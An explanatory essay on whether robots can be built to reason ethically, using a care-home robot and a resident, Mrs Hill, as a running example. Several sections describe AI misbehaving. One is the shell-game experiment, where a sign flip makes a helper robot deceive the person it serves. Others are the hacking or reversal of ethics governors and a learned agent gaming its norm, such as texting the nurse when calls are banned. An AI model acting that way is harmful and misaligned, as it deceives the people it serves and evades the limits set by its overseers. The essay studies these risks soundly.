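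Some researchers expect moral robots to win public trust. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think it is inconsistent to say robots are too unpredictable to program in advance and still expect people to trust them. Alejandro Rosas replies that the dangerously unpredictable robots are those that understand the world but have no moral rules. Formosa and Ryan concede that ethical rules can make a machine harder to predict. For example, an ordinary bomb explodes unless it malfunctions, but a weapon with ethical constraints might not explode if it detects a child. Winfield doubts that ethics would increase trust. He thinks it would be more useful if an older person could ask a care robot what it would do if she fell and get a plain answer.

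Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use two examples against the hope that moral robots would prevent misuse. In one, a woman who has been drinking tries to escape a violent partner, but her car has a breathalyser and will not start. In the other, an older person asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. They argue that it is unclear what a good machine would do in such cases. But the breathalyser is the kind of machine they recommend, with a fixed rule and no moral reasoning, and it stops the woman from escaping. Formosa and Ryan point out that a car without moral reasoning cannot take the danger she is in into account.

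The wine is an easier case because the right choice depends largely on what the robot is for. Erica Neely, also among the eight, compares a general household robot to a grabbing tool for reaching high shelves. Such a robot extends its owner's reach, so it should bring the wine. A robot whose owner has asked it to look after her health has more reason to refuse, though not if she is dying and wants only to be comfortable. The makers can settle much of this when they decide what kind of robot they are selling.

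Robots might also reason better than people, since they do not get tired or angry. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that nobody can call a machine better without a standard of moral truth, and that people who hand their moral decisions to machines may lose the skill of making them. Adam Poulsen compares the worry about losing this skill to Socrates' fear that writing would ruin people's memories. Formosa and Ryan add that a driver in a sudden emergency acts on instinct, while a car's software may have time to take moral considerations into account. Much of that advantage would remain if people had worked out the car's response in advance.

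The last reason is that building moral robots teaches people about morality. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson trained a program on medical cases that experts had judged. Sharkey (2017) reports in *Can we program or train robots to be good?* that they credit it with a new principle for patients who reject treatment. A health worker should challenge the decision if the patient is not deciding fully autonomously and the decision would either do any harm or forgo a large benefit. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt that such work reveals much about how people reason, because emotion and circumstance heavily influence human judgement. Even if they are wrong, researchers can learn from building the robot without anyone selling it.

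Their own proposal allows for this. They want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, while academics continue to study them. In 2019, Winfield called the proposal premature because commercial development had not started.

### Sharkey's doubts

Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, doubts that anyone can make a robot moral. Sharkey reviewed the working examples in 2017 and found that each covered only a narrow setting. Winfield's robot kept other robots out of a hole, and the Andersons' robot decided whether to remind a patient about medicine or report a refusal. Sharkey would drop the word "ethical" and describe the Andersons' work as patient reminders and Arkin's governor as a military adviser. In Sharkey's view, grander names encourage people to give robots decisions that robots are unfit to make.

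A second paper, *Can robots be responsible moral agents?* (Sharkey, 2017), draws on the philosopher Patricia Churchland's account of how morality developed. Mammals feel pain and try to avoid it, and the chemistry of attachment extends that concern to their young and their companions. Social pain, such as that of exclusion, then helps people absorb shared standards. A robot lacks this basis for morality because it feels no pain, even if someone takes off one of its wheels. It can only act as if it cared about itself or anyone else.

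Language models can now discuss a wide range of social situations, so the narrowness of the 2017 systems is a weaker objection than it was. The biological argument does not depend on how capable the software is, but it gives stronger support to the claim that robots deserve no praise or blame than to the claim that they will choose badly. The Andersons reply that feelings often lead people to behave unethically, and that a robot only needs to recognise the feelings of the people around it.

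Sharkey's argument about responsibility is more persuasive. Nobody praises an automatic door for letting through a person with a heavy parcel. If a landmine assessed its surroundings before exploding, people would still have written the rules it followed and put it there. People are also responsible for a robot that is trained instead of programmed, because someone chose the training and decided to release the robot.

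Sharkey concludes that people should keep robots out of roles that need moral judgement. Examples include a teacher who decides when to punish a child, a police officer who may use force, and even a bartender who decides which customers to serve. Another is a carer who decides when to stop an older person from taking a risk or when to share private information about them. This restriction would rule out most of the care robot's decisions about Mrs Hill.

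### The shell game

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) raise a different worry, which applies even if the moral reasoning works. They imagine a woman playing a shell game, guessing which cup hides a ball. Her robot, Walter, has X-ray vision and can point out the right cup.

The experiment used two 60-centimetre Nao humanoids in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. A red Nao stood in for the woman and a blue one was the assistant. Two marked positions on the floor served as the cups. Only the assistant had information about which position was correct when the red robot set off towards one of them.

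About once a second, the assistant's software went through three steps:

1. It listed five possible acts: do nothing, walk to the left position, walk to the right one, point left or point right.
2. It predicted where both robots would end up after each act. It inferred the red robot's goal from its direction of movement and assumed that the red robot would go wherever the assistant pointed.
3. It scored each predicted outcome and chose the act with the highest score.

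The 2016 preprint by Vanderelst and Winfield gives the formula. For a robot that ends up d metres from the wrong position, the score is

q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (d − 0.25)))

A robot at the wrong position scores about 0.08, and one at the correct position scores close to 1. The software calculates this score for the "human" and for the assistant, and one line of code determines how it uses the two scores.

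| Version | Score it maximises | If the "human" heads for the correct position | If the "human" heads for the wrong position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's | The assistant does nothing. | It points to the correct position. |
| Competitive | Its own | It goes to the correct position itself and gets in the way. | It goes to the correct position itself. |
| Aggressive | Minus the human's | It points to the wrong position. | It does nothing. |

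Adding a minus sign is enough to turn the helper into the aggressive version, because helping someone requires knowing a good deal about them. The helper has to predict where the player is going, what she stands to lose and how she will respond to a hint. It can use the same predictions to find the hint that would hurt her most. A care robot that had learned which suggestions Mrs Hill usually accepts could use that knowledge to get her to take her pills or to hand over her savings.

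The experiment demonstrates this in a very simple case. The red robot always followed the assistant's hints, whereas a person would probably stop listening after losing a few times. Vanderelst and Winfield also argue that robots with explicit ethics are unusually vulnerable because a few rules control so much of their behaviour, but they did not compare them with a robot without such rules. An ordinary driverless car also has to predict where pedestrians will walk and treat hitting them as a bad outcome, so reversing that part of its software might be just as deadly.

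### Robots that can only block acts

The shell game is weaker evidence against a component that can only block actions. Such a component could not have made the assistant point, so it could not have helped the player. With its rules reversed, it could not have misled the player either, unless other software had already proposed pointing to the wrong cup. A blocker can also use simple rules, such as a ban on attacks near cultural landmarks, so it needs to know less about what people want.

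This protection is weaker if the blocker filters a whole list of acts. In *Ethical robots* (Robohub), Winfield describes a robot whose similar simulator only suppresses unsafe acts and leaves the ordinary controller to choose from the rest. If an attacker reversed the safety test, the controller could choose only unsafe acts. A blocker that receives one proposed act at a time, and can only allow it or stop the robot, gives an attacker less control.

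The danger also depends on which actions the rest of the software generates. Without its governor, Arkin's simulated drone would have attacked every enemy, so an attacker would only have to switch the governor off. Switching off the governor would be much less dangerous in a care robot whose ordinary software only generates actions like fetching and telephoning, though a reversed governor could still block the robot's calls for help.

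One defence is to make the robot check its ethical rules against a secure server. In the 2016 preprint, a failed check disables the robot, whereas in the 2018 paper the robot carries on without its ethical rules. Carrying on might be reasonable for the care robot, but Arkin's drone would lose its safeguard just when someone had tampered with it. Vanderelst and Winfield expect determined attackers to get past such defences anyway, perhaps by stealing the keys.

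### A builder who changed his mind

Winfield has changed his mind about ethical robots twice. He recalled in a June 2025 talk at Cranfield University that until 2014 he thought it impossible to build a robot that chose its actions by ethical rules. He then built one, which he believes was the first demonstration of an explicitly ethical robot. In a video for the World Economic Forum's *How to build an ethical robot* (2016), he asked whether people who can build even minimally ethical robots are morally compelled to do so. The 2016 preprint on the shell game still advocated building them but called for laws to prevent misuse.

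In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (Robohub, February 2018), Alan Winfield wrote that two years earlier he had thought the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks, but he was no longer sure, for three reasons. A dishonest manufacturer might build in subtly unethical behaviour to exploit vulnerable users, much as Volkswagen cheated on diesel emissions tests. A user or technician might change adjustable ethics settings, by mistake or on purpose. Worst of all, someone might hack the ethics settings of a whole fleet of driverless cars and turn them into weapons.

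Removing the adjustable settings would deal with the second risk, but Winfield saw no technical fix for dishonest manufacturers and no reliable one for hacking. He concluded that the risks cast serious doubt on putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots, even with strong governance.

The "probably" in the title of the 2025 talk leaves some room for doubt, and Winfield objects only to using these robots in the real world. In his 2019 replies he defended building them in the laboratory to find out what machinery moral behaviour requires. He told the Cranfield audience that ethics for the people who make and use robots is much more pressing than ethics for the robots themselves.

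### Leaving ethics out is also a design choice

In their 2009 book *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen argued, with qualifications, that people have a moral duty to try to build ethical robots. They distinguish operational morality, in which a machine's conduct depends on its designers' and users' decisions, from functional morality, in which the machine can assess moral challenges itself. The behaviour of a robot that works among people therefore depends on moral decisions even if it has no ethical software. In the later version of Winfield's consequence engine, for example, a navigation setting determined which of two people the robot always saved.

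Arkin makes a similar case about weapons. He believes robots can behave better in battle than human soldiers, though he does not expect them to behave perfectly. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can take risks that a frightened soldier would not. It can also combine information faster, feels no anger, and can report misconduct by the troops around it. If armies are going to use armed robots anyway, they would lose these possible restraints by leaving out the ethical governor.

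Critics dispute both that Arkin's governor would restrain a robot and that armed robots will be used anyway. Sharkey cites Matthias's objection that the military can override the governor when it considers the target important enough, which makes the governor's restrictions closer to advice. Christof Heyns, then a United Nations expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that robots should not make lethal decisions at all. If governments agreed, nobody would have to choose between an armed robot with a governor and one without.

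Sceptics can accept that leaving ethics out is a design choice, since they want people to make such choices openly and take responsibility for them. They disagree with Wallach and Allen about how much people can decide in advance. Rosas points out that if a machine has only a few tasks, programmers can apply the ethical principles themselves and give the machine only the resulting rules. But the list of rules may never be complete for a robot that does everything in someone's home.

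Van Wynsberghe, Robbins and Sharkey would not give a robot that job. The Andersons object that there are too few human carers, and that a well-behaved machine is better than nobody for an older person who wants to stay at home. People like Mrs Hill would therefore lose out if robots were kept from this job. How much they would lose depends on whether narrower machines and more staff could do most of the same work.

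### What the sceptics would put in its place

Designers who restrict robots to narrow tasks still have ethical questions to answer. BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design and application of robots that the British Standards Institution published in 2016, gives them a method. Elektor Magazine's *Ethical Robots and Robot Ethics* reports that Winfield belonged to the working group that proposed it and that he hoped it would become the world's first standard on robot ethics.

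Under BS 8611, designers carry out an ethical risk assessment, in which they look for ethical hazards much as they look for physical ones under ISO 12100, and then reduce the risks they find. For a care robot, these hazards might include a resident who believes the robot loves her, a camera that films her undressing, or a family that visits less often because the robot is there. Arkin's governor and Winfield's consequence engine would not catch any of these, because no single act by the robot causes the harm. But BS 8611 is guidance, so a careless maker can ignore it unless customers or regulators insist on it.

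Event recorders would help people find out what went wrong. In 2017, Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", modelled on aircraft flight recorders. It would continuously store what the robot's sensors detected and what its software was doing. If Mrs Hill's ambulance came late, investigators could check when the robot found her, what she told it and when it messaged the nurse. The recorder would need no moral judgement. It would, however, hold an intimate record of her life, so the home would need strict rules about who could read it.

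Someone who wants moral judgement kept out of robots might give Mrs Hill little more than a mobile fall alarm. When she moved in, the staff would ask her whom to call if she fell, and after a fall the robot would call that person. She would have made the moral decision herself, in good health and with time to think. But if she later fell and told the robot not to call, it would have two conflicting instructions from her, and its makers would already have had to decide which one it should follow.

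## Can a robot recognise an ethical conflict?

When Mrs Hill gives her robot two conflicting instructions, it can halt or ask the nurse about them only if its software checks them against each other. Otherwise it will follow whichever instruction the software gives priority, without detecting the conflict.

Software can already find conflicts between written rules, even before a robot goes into use. It is much less reliable when nobody anticipated the conflict, because it has to work out which facts matter. Since most of a care robot's decisions involve no conflict, even a very accurate detector can raise far more false alarms than true ones.

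### Where recognition can fail

To recognise an ethical conflict, a robot has to perceive the facts, pick out those that matter morally, identify which norms apply, predict what each option would lead to, and detect that no option satisfies every norm. If each step succeeded 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, the robot would complete all five in about 77 percent of cases.

Perception fails if the camera software mistakes Mrs Hill for a heap of bedding, or if the microphone misses the "don't" in "don't call anyone". It also fails if the robot raises a false alarm because it detects a fall when she is on the floor doing her stretches.

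The camera also records her slippers, a lamp and an open wardrobe. The leg she is not moving matters far more than these, and an empty packet of sleeping pills under the bed might too. Nobody can list in advance every object that might matter in a bedroom, and a robot could identify the packet correctly but still treat it as litter.

The robot also needs the right norms. If its makers gave it a duty to get help but no duty to respect a competent adult's choice, it will call an ambulance over her objections without detecting a conflict.

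Whether the norms conflict depends on what happens next. By waiting, the robot can respect Mrs Hill's wishes and keep her safe if she will be back on her feet in ten minutes, but it cannot do both if she will still be there in the morning. The robot needs evidence to predict which will happen, and that evidence may come late. In the 25-square world that Dennis and colleagues used to test the consequence engine, the robot could not tell that a person was in danger until the person had taken a step towards the hole.

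Finally, the robot has to compare its options with its norms, so the result depends on which options it considers. A robot that considers only calling an ambulance and doing nothing may find a conflict that would disappear if it also considered asking whether her daughter could come. Including an option that the robot cannot carry out can hide a real conflict.

### Finding a clash between written rules

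Computers are best at this final comparison. Several research groups write norms for robots as SLEEC rules, short for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Each rule has a trigger and a required response, often with a deadline and exceptions. The prototype home robot's original rules about smoke alarms and falls can be simplified to:

- **Smoke rule:** when SmokeAlarm then CallForHelp within 2 minutes
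- **Fall rule:** when PersonOnFloor and personObjects then not CallForHelp within 4 minutes

A set of rules is satisfiable in a given situation if some course of action would obey all of them, and a program that tests for this is a satisfiability checker. Suppose the robot finds Mrs Hill at minute 0 and she objects to a call. The smoke alarm sounds at minute s, and the robot calls for help at minute c. The rules then become:

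smoke rule: s ≤ c ≤ s + 2

fall rule: c > 4

If the alarm sounds at minute 3, a call at four and a half minutes obeys both rules. If it sounds in the first two minutes, no call can obey both. Calinescu and colleagues proposed cutting the ban to one minute. A call that obeys both rules is then always possible, because the call must come after minute 1 and the deadline, two minutes after the alarm, is never earlier than minute 2.

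A careful reader might spot this clash without software, but clashes are harder to spot in larger sets of rules, because three rules can clash even when any two of them are compatible. In an example from *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024), one rule requires a robot to keep a deaf patient company after a fall, and another forbids it to keep a patient company when it calls support. The robot could obey both by not calling. If a third rule required a call after every fall, the robot could obey any two of the rules after a fall, but not all three.

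Their tool first searches for a situation that triggers a rule and leaves the robot no way to comply. It then proves that no behaviour in that situation would satisfy all the rules. From the proof, it identifies the rules responsible and highlights the conflicting clauses. In the example of the deaf patient, it displays the fall, the call for support, the patient's deafness and the companionship that the robot cannot provide.

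Feng and colleagues tried the tool on nine systems, including the prototype home robot, a robot that helps people dress and a system that monitors drivers' attention. Teams that included ethicists, lawyers, psychologists and engineers wrote 233 rules for them. The tool took less than a minute per system on a laptop and found 20 conflicts, eight in the driver-monitoring system and three in the home robot. The teams judged all 20 to be real.

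The team members had already reviewed the rules by hand and agreed on them, but had missed these conflicts. Each conflict involved only two or three rules and depended on two or three of the 20 to 33 facts that the system tracked. The team members also co-wrote the paper, although they worked separately from the tool's developers.

People still have to decide which norm should give way, so they need to understand what the checker has found. An early version of the tool listed the value of every tracked fact at every moment, which its users found excessive. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that shows only the facts mentioned in the conflicting rules, which removed more than 80 percent of the values. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer all resolved problems faster with it, though four people are too few to show how much it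 helps in general.

Some conflicts arise only after a task has begun. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), a patient's new consent terms take effect while a system is monitoring the patient's vital signs outdoors. The new terms forbid this tracking, but stopping it would defeat the monitoring goal, so the controller gets stuck. The designers found this conflict with the same checker.

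A robot could also run such checks while it works. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) translates SLEEC rules into a form that standard solvers on robot development platforms can process. When Mrs Hill gives a new instruction, her robot could compare it with her earlier ones.

A checker can find conflicts only between norms that someone has written, and only from information that the robot's sensors can supply. If nobody wrote a rule against telling the nurse about a competent adult's minor fall, the checker will find no conflict in telling her. The robot also has to record Mrs Hill's assent as yes or no, even if her answer is "I don't want to be a bother."

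Engineers can reduce the first problem by listing outcomes the robot must avoid and using the checker to test whether the rules allow any of them. Feng and colleagues found 38 genuine gaps this way, but someone still had to think of each bad outcome first.

### Facts that come in degrees

Many morally relevant facts are not clearly true or false. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) handles them with fuzzy logic, which gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Its example is a nursing-home robot whose user asks it to open the curtains. The robot should open them if she is dressed. If she is undressed, it should refuse unless she is highly distressed.

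The user sets the values for clothing herself. In one example, a top is worth 0.4, trousers or a skirt 0.5 and a nightgown 0.8. She counts as dressed when the total is at least 0.8. A top and trousers add up to 0.9, so the robot may open the curtains.

To estimate distress, the robot uses her age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. A table assigns each combination of readings a distress level of 0.2 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 0.8 (high). Real readings often fall between categories, so the robot takes a weighted average:

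distress = sum of (level × fit) ÷ sum of fit

The fit measures how closely the readings match each row of the table. In the worked example, the score of 0.635 exceeds the threshold of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains even if the user is undressed.

That score is closer to the typical value for medium distress than to the one for high distress. With a threshold of 0.65, halfway between the two values, the robot would have kept the curtains closed. Fuzzy logic lets the robot represent how distressed the user seems, but someone still has to decide how much distress justifies exposing her to the street. The robot can also mistake a fever for distress, because a fever raises both temperature and heart rate. Assadi and Inverardi illustrate the method with a single case and do not test it on people.

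### Learning reasons from corrections

A robot might instead learn its norms from people who correct it. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built a simulated agent that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. It may meet people on the bridge, and others may fall into the water and drown unless it rescues them. A "moral judge", which in the experiments was another program, tells the agent when it has neglected a duty. The agent then adds the missing reason to its list:

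person in the water → obligation to rescue them

person on the bridge → obligation not to push them off

The agent has a conflict when both facts hold and it cannot meet both obligations. The judge trained it to put rescue first. In 1,000 test runs, it delivered the package every time and carried out a rescue in all 631 runs that needed one. It detected a conflict in 44 runs and pushed someone off the bridge in all of those runs and only in those runs.

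Designers can inspect the agent's reasons and see how it ranks them, an advantage over a system that only produces a score. But the simulation gives the agent labels such as "person in the water", so it never has to perceive the facts or work out which of them matter.

The agent's version of one norm also differed from the judge's. The judge expected it to stay off the bridge until the other person had left. Its training penalised only pushes, so it learned to step onto an occupied bridge as long as it pushed nobody. Similarly, a care robot that learned to respect Mrs Hill's ban on calls might text the nurse instead.

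### Weighing two people's claims

A robot can recognise an ethical conflict more easily when two people ask it for different things. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot in a public building that is guiding Alice, who has a small child with her, to a bathroom she urgently needs. Bob, who is elderly, interrupts and asks for the pharmacy.

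Each of them has given the robot a profile that ranks from 1 to 5 how much priority people in various situations should have. The ranks apply to everyone, including the person who chose them.

| Profile | Has a small child | Is in a hurry | Is elderly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Bob's | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The robot simulates a negotiation between Alice and Bob. It starts with Bob's claim because he is interrupting. His age is worth 2 by Alice's ranks and her own situation is worth 4 + 3 = 7, so his claim fails. The robot then tests Alice's claim that she has a child with her. That is worth 5 by Bob's ranks and his age is worth 4, so her claim succeeds and the robot stays with her. If neither claim succeeds, the robot uses a default rule such as first come, first served.

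Reichert and colleagues tested the software in simulation on 90 cases, covering every pair of ten fictional users with each user in both roles. Every result matched the one the researchers had worked out by hand, and decisions typically took 1 to 1.6 seconds. Since the researchers derived the expected results from the same profiles, the test shows that the software follows the method correctly, but not that the method is fair.

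Adding up ranks can produce odd results. Alice's full profile gives people with health conditions a 5, so an elderly person with a small child, at 2 + 4 = 6, would go ahead of someone who is ill. Emergencies bypass the negotiation, which prevents the worst cases. If two residents have fallen and their circumstances are otherwise the same, their scores are equal and the robot helps whoever asked first. An unconscious resident cannot ask, so the robot would have to find out some other way that she needs help.

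### What learned models can detect

Large models trained on text and images might recognise morally relevant situations that nobody listed in advance. Google DeepMind tests the safety judgement of such models with its ASIMOV benchmarks. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes the first version, in which a model receives an instruction and a written description of the context, sometimes with a picture of the scene. The model judges whether the instruction is desirable, and the researchers measure how well its answers agree with people's.

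They also test whether a "robot constitution", a set of written rules such as Asimov's Three Laws, brings the model's answers closer to people's. Part of the question is how specific the rules should be, since broader rules cover more situations but leave more to interpretation.

A designer could have the model classify every option, since classifying one instruction at a time doesn't reveal a conflict. If the model classified both "call for help" and "do not call" as undesirable, that would suggest a conflict. However, a model that was right 90 percent of the time on each option, with independent errors, would get both right only 81 percent of the time.

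The written context also makes the task easier, because whoever wrote it has already chosen which facts to include. A model that gives a sensible answer about "a resident who refuses help and may have a broken leg" might not notice the injury in an hour of video from the resident's bedroom.

Some newer tests use video. The model must identify a danger and find the last moment when someone could prevent the injury. In an example from Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, the danger is an electric shock and the last chance to intervene comes at 3.5 seconds.

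In July 2026 the company released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans tasks for robots and monitors their progress. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports large gains on two safety benchmarks. One tests whether a model keeps to physical constraints, such as a limit on how much the robot may lift, and the other tests whether it detects people nearby. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, lists the scores alongside those of the previous version, ER 1.6, and two general-purpose models.

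| Benchmark | ER 1.6 | Opus 5 | GPT 5.6 Sol | ER 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following safety instructions | 47.2% | 95.9% | 91.4% | 97.9% |
| Detecting people within 1 metre | 51.1% | 77.1% | 83.4% | 93.0% |

ER 1.6 came out in April 2026, so the score for following safety instructions doubled in about four months. But both benchmarks concern physical hazards, not conflicts between norms.

A new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, comes closer to testing for ethical conflict. It measures whether a model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). A model could do all three well and still fail to recognise that a safe, feasible and clear order would wrong somebody. For example, it might obey an order to show Mrs Hill's medical record to a visitor.

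Google DeepMind does not present these models as safety equipment. Its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare. The company also describes the feature that stops work when people come near as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". For a related model that runs on the robot itself, Google DeepMind (2026) recommends adding hardware-specific safety mechanisms.

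### Ten false alarms a day

Suppose a care robot makes 1,000 decisions a day, and one in 10,000 involves a real ethical conflict. Its detector is right 99 percent of the time, both when there is a conflict and when there is not. Over 1,000 days, the robot makes a million decisions:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conflict | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No conflict | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

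Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1 percent, are real. The robot raises about ten false alarms a day and one true alarm every ten days. In a care home with 12 such robots, staff would receive about 120 false alarms a day. If each took five minutes to deal with, staff would spend ten hours a day on them.

For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to raise a false alarm in no more than about one in 10,000 harmless decisions, instead of one in 100. The language model in the 2026 neuro-symbolic governor wrongly flagged about 22 percent of the acceptable examples in its test. At that rate, the robot would raise more than 200 false alarms a day.

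The 99 percent detector misses one real conflict in 1,000 days (24,000 hours), or about 4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Performance level d requires a safety circuit to have fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, so the detector misses conflicts at more than 40 times the highest rate that level allows. The comparison is rough, because many missed conflicts would hurt nobody and a failed circuit stays broken until someone repairs it.

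The 99 percent figure would also be hard to verify. Engineers can test a relay thousands of times in a laboratory, but this robot would meet only 100 real conflicts in nearly three years, and a person would have to review its harmless-looking decisions to find any conflicts it had missed. Staged conflicts would speed up the testing, but they might be easier to detect than real ones.

A second detector could check each alarm before it reached the staff. If it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would cut false alarms from ten a day to one every ten days, and about half the remaining alarms would be real. The two together would miss about 2 percent of real conflicts instead of 1 percent. Two models trained on similar data probably make many of the same mistakes, so false alarms would fall by less than this.

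Running the detector only in situations where conflicts are common may be more useful. If one in 20 falls involved a real conflict, about 84 percent of the same detector's alarms after falls would be real. Designers could therefore use a written rule to start the check when someone is on the floor, and a learned model to look for facts that the rule leaves out. However, the robot would not check for conflicts elsewhere, such as when a visitor asks it to fetch a wallet.

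### When people disagree about whether there is a conflict

These calculations assume that someone can say which conflicts are real. Mrs Hill's daughter might think that an injured woman's objection to an ambulance carries no weight. The night nurse might think that the robot has no duty to call once a competent adult has refused help. They would want the robot to do opposite things, but neither would see a conflict, because each thinks only one norm applies. Someone who accepts both norms would see a conflict. If all three labelled the case for a training set, the robot's makers would have to decide whose label to use.

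The same problem arises with written rules. Feng and colleagues' teams had to discuss whether letting patients disconnect their health sensors was bad behaviour. Until they decided, the checker could not determine whether the rules had a gap.

Calinescu and colleagues accept that the people concerned may never agree on a robot's requirements, and they count cancelling the project as a good outcome in that case. Cancelling it over one disputed rule would be excessive, though, if the robot could do useful work without the disputed capability. A care home might still want a robot that fetches and carries, even if its staff could not agree on when it should call an ambulance.

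Dargasz's agent doesn't need general agreement because it takes its priorities from whoever acts as the judge. Dargasz programmed several judges with different priorities. An agent whose judge gave top priority to the ban on pushing could leave someone to drown and still pass that judge's test. Its score would measure how well it had learned the judge's ranking, not whether the ranking was right.

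A training set could record how people disagree instead of a single answer. If six out of ten people would call an ambulance and four would not, the model could learn to predict that split, and the robot could recognise a disputed case by a close split and ask someone. But the split depends on whom the researchers ask. If everyone in the sample were under 40, the model might predict near-unanimous support for calling an ambulance, when many people of Mrs Hill's age would rather stay at home.

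## Is a stopped robot a safe robot?

If people cannot agree on whether a situation is an ethical conflict, a robot's makers could program it to halt whenever there is doubt. This is a good fallback only if halting does no harm. A factory arm is usually safe to halt because it stays fixed to the floor when someone cuts its power. But a two-legged robot may fall on someone, a stopped car may block an ambulance, and a robot that freezes while lifting a patient leaves the patient suspended in the air.

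### Robots that need power to stand

Most robots are statically stable, meaning they stay upright without power. A two-legged robot is dynamically stable, so it must constantly adjust its legs to keep its balance. In t3n's *Warum humanoide Roboter ihre eigenen Sicherheitsregeln brauchen*, Aaron Prather, who led a study group on humanoids at the engineers' institute IEEE, explains that cutting the power makes a traditional robot stand still but will probably make a humanoid fall over. He says this may be more dangerous than letting it keep walking.

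Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg), Mint reports. Suppose one is 1.8 metres tall and topples stiffly, like a pole pivoting at its feet. Its centre of mass starts about 0.9 metres up, so the fall releases

energy = mass × gravity × height = 90 × 9.8 × 0.9 ≈ 790 joules

The top of the pole would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second, or 26 km/h. From a lean of five degrees, the fall would take little more than a second, so a person beside it would have hardly any time to move. Real robots have knees that may buckle, which makes the fall less violent, but some are heavier. InfoCity's *Представлен Digit 5* (2026) lists Digit 5, a warehouse humanoid from the American company Agility Robotics, at 128.8 kg.

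Brakes that lock a robot's joints hold a fixed arm in place, but a humanoid whose joints lock in the middle of a step is left on one foot and may fall. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), an IEEE group's report, therefore warns that designers must assume a locked pose is unstable. It also finds that specialised robot safety standards are written for robots with a base that is fixed or stays upright by itself.

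The group doubts that engineers can rate balance in failures per hour, as they rate a stop circuit. A robot's balance depends on the floor, the load, what the robot is doing and how hard someone bumps into it, and it can fall even when every part is working. The group recommends testing robots by pushing them, making them walk over uneven ground or giving them awkward loads. It concedes that nobody has yet proved that a robot that passes these tests will stay upright at work.

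ISO 25785-1, a standard now in development, will cover industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. Carole Franklin of the American trade association A3 told ZDNet Korea that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it and aimed to publish it around May 2028. Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics, who leads the working group, told t3n that the group wants to standardise the goal and let designers choose how to meet it. For example, one maker might have its robot kneel, while another might make its robot very light.

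ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, still a committee draft, will not cover Mrs Hill's bedroom, because it applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. The draft refers designers of household robots to other standards, such as ISO 13482 on personal care robots. ISO 13482 calls for designers to minimise the risk of overturning, but Prather and Keller point out that it relies on stability tests for wheelchairs. A maker could therefore sell a humanoid for home care before any standard explains how to test whether it will fall on its owner.

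### Kneeling, collapsing and wheels

Prather and Keller offer a scale for classifying what a robot does after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power. They present it as an example for a future committee to improve on.

| Level | The robot's response |
|---|---|
| 0 | It cuts power to everything at once. |
| 1 | It applies brakes to absorb its motion. |
| 2 | It curls up to take less space, whatever is around it. |
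| 3 | It checks its surroundings and moves to a safe state as quickly and safely as it can. |
| 4 | It always works in such a way that a failure or power loss would not endanger anyone nearby. |

The German company Neura Robotics has built something close to level 2. If a knee joint stops responding, its 80 kg humanoid tries to regain its balance. If that fails, the robot collapses onto itself like an imploding building, the company's founder told the Wall Street Journal. This keeps the fall within a small area, but a toddler holding the robot's leg would be in that area.

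Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an early design in which a safety controller outside the robot could stop it. When communication broke down, the robot fell. Stopping when the signal disappears is good practice for a wheeled machine, but it created a new hazard for this robot. The company later put a safety computer inside the robot and added a controlled stop before the power goes off, but it still kept every working robot behind barriers.

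Digit 5, which the company announced in September 2026, is meant to work without them. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that it steers around people, stands still to let them pass, or sits down if someone comes very close. If sitting lowers the robot's centre of mass from 90 to 45 centimetres, a fall releases half as much energy. But the robot must first detect the person and then have time to sit. A sudden loss of power would leave it no time unless it kept reserve power for its joints, which the IEEE scale lists as a refinement of level 3. The company plans to give customers early access in the first half of 2027, according to *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* (TecnoAndroid), so buyers will have to judge the design about a year before the standard is due.

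Keeping people at a distance is simpler, but it takes a lot of room. Prather and Keller give the example of a safety zone whose radius equals the robot's height, stretched in the direction the robot is moving. For a robot 1.8 metres tall, the zone covers about 10 square metres even when the robot is still, which is most of a small bedroom.

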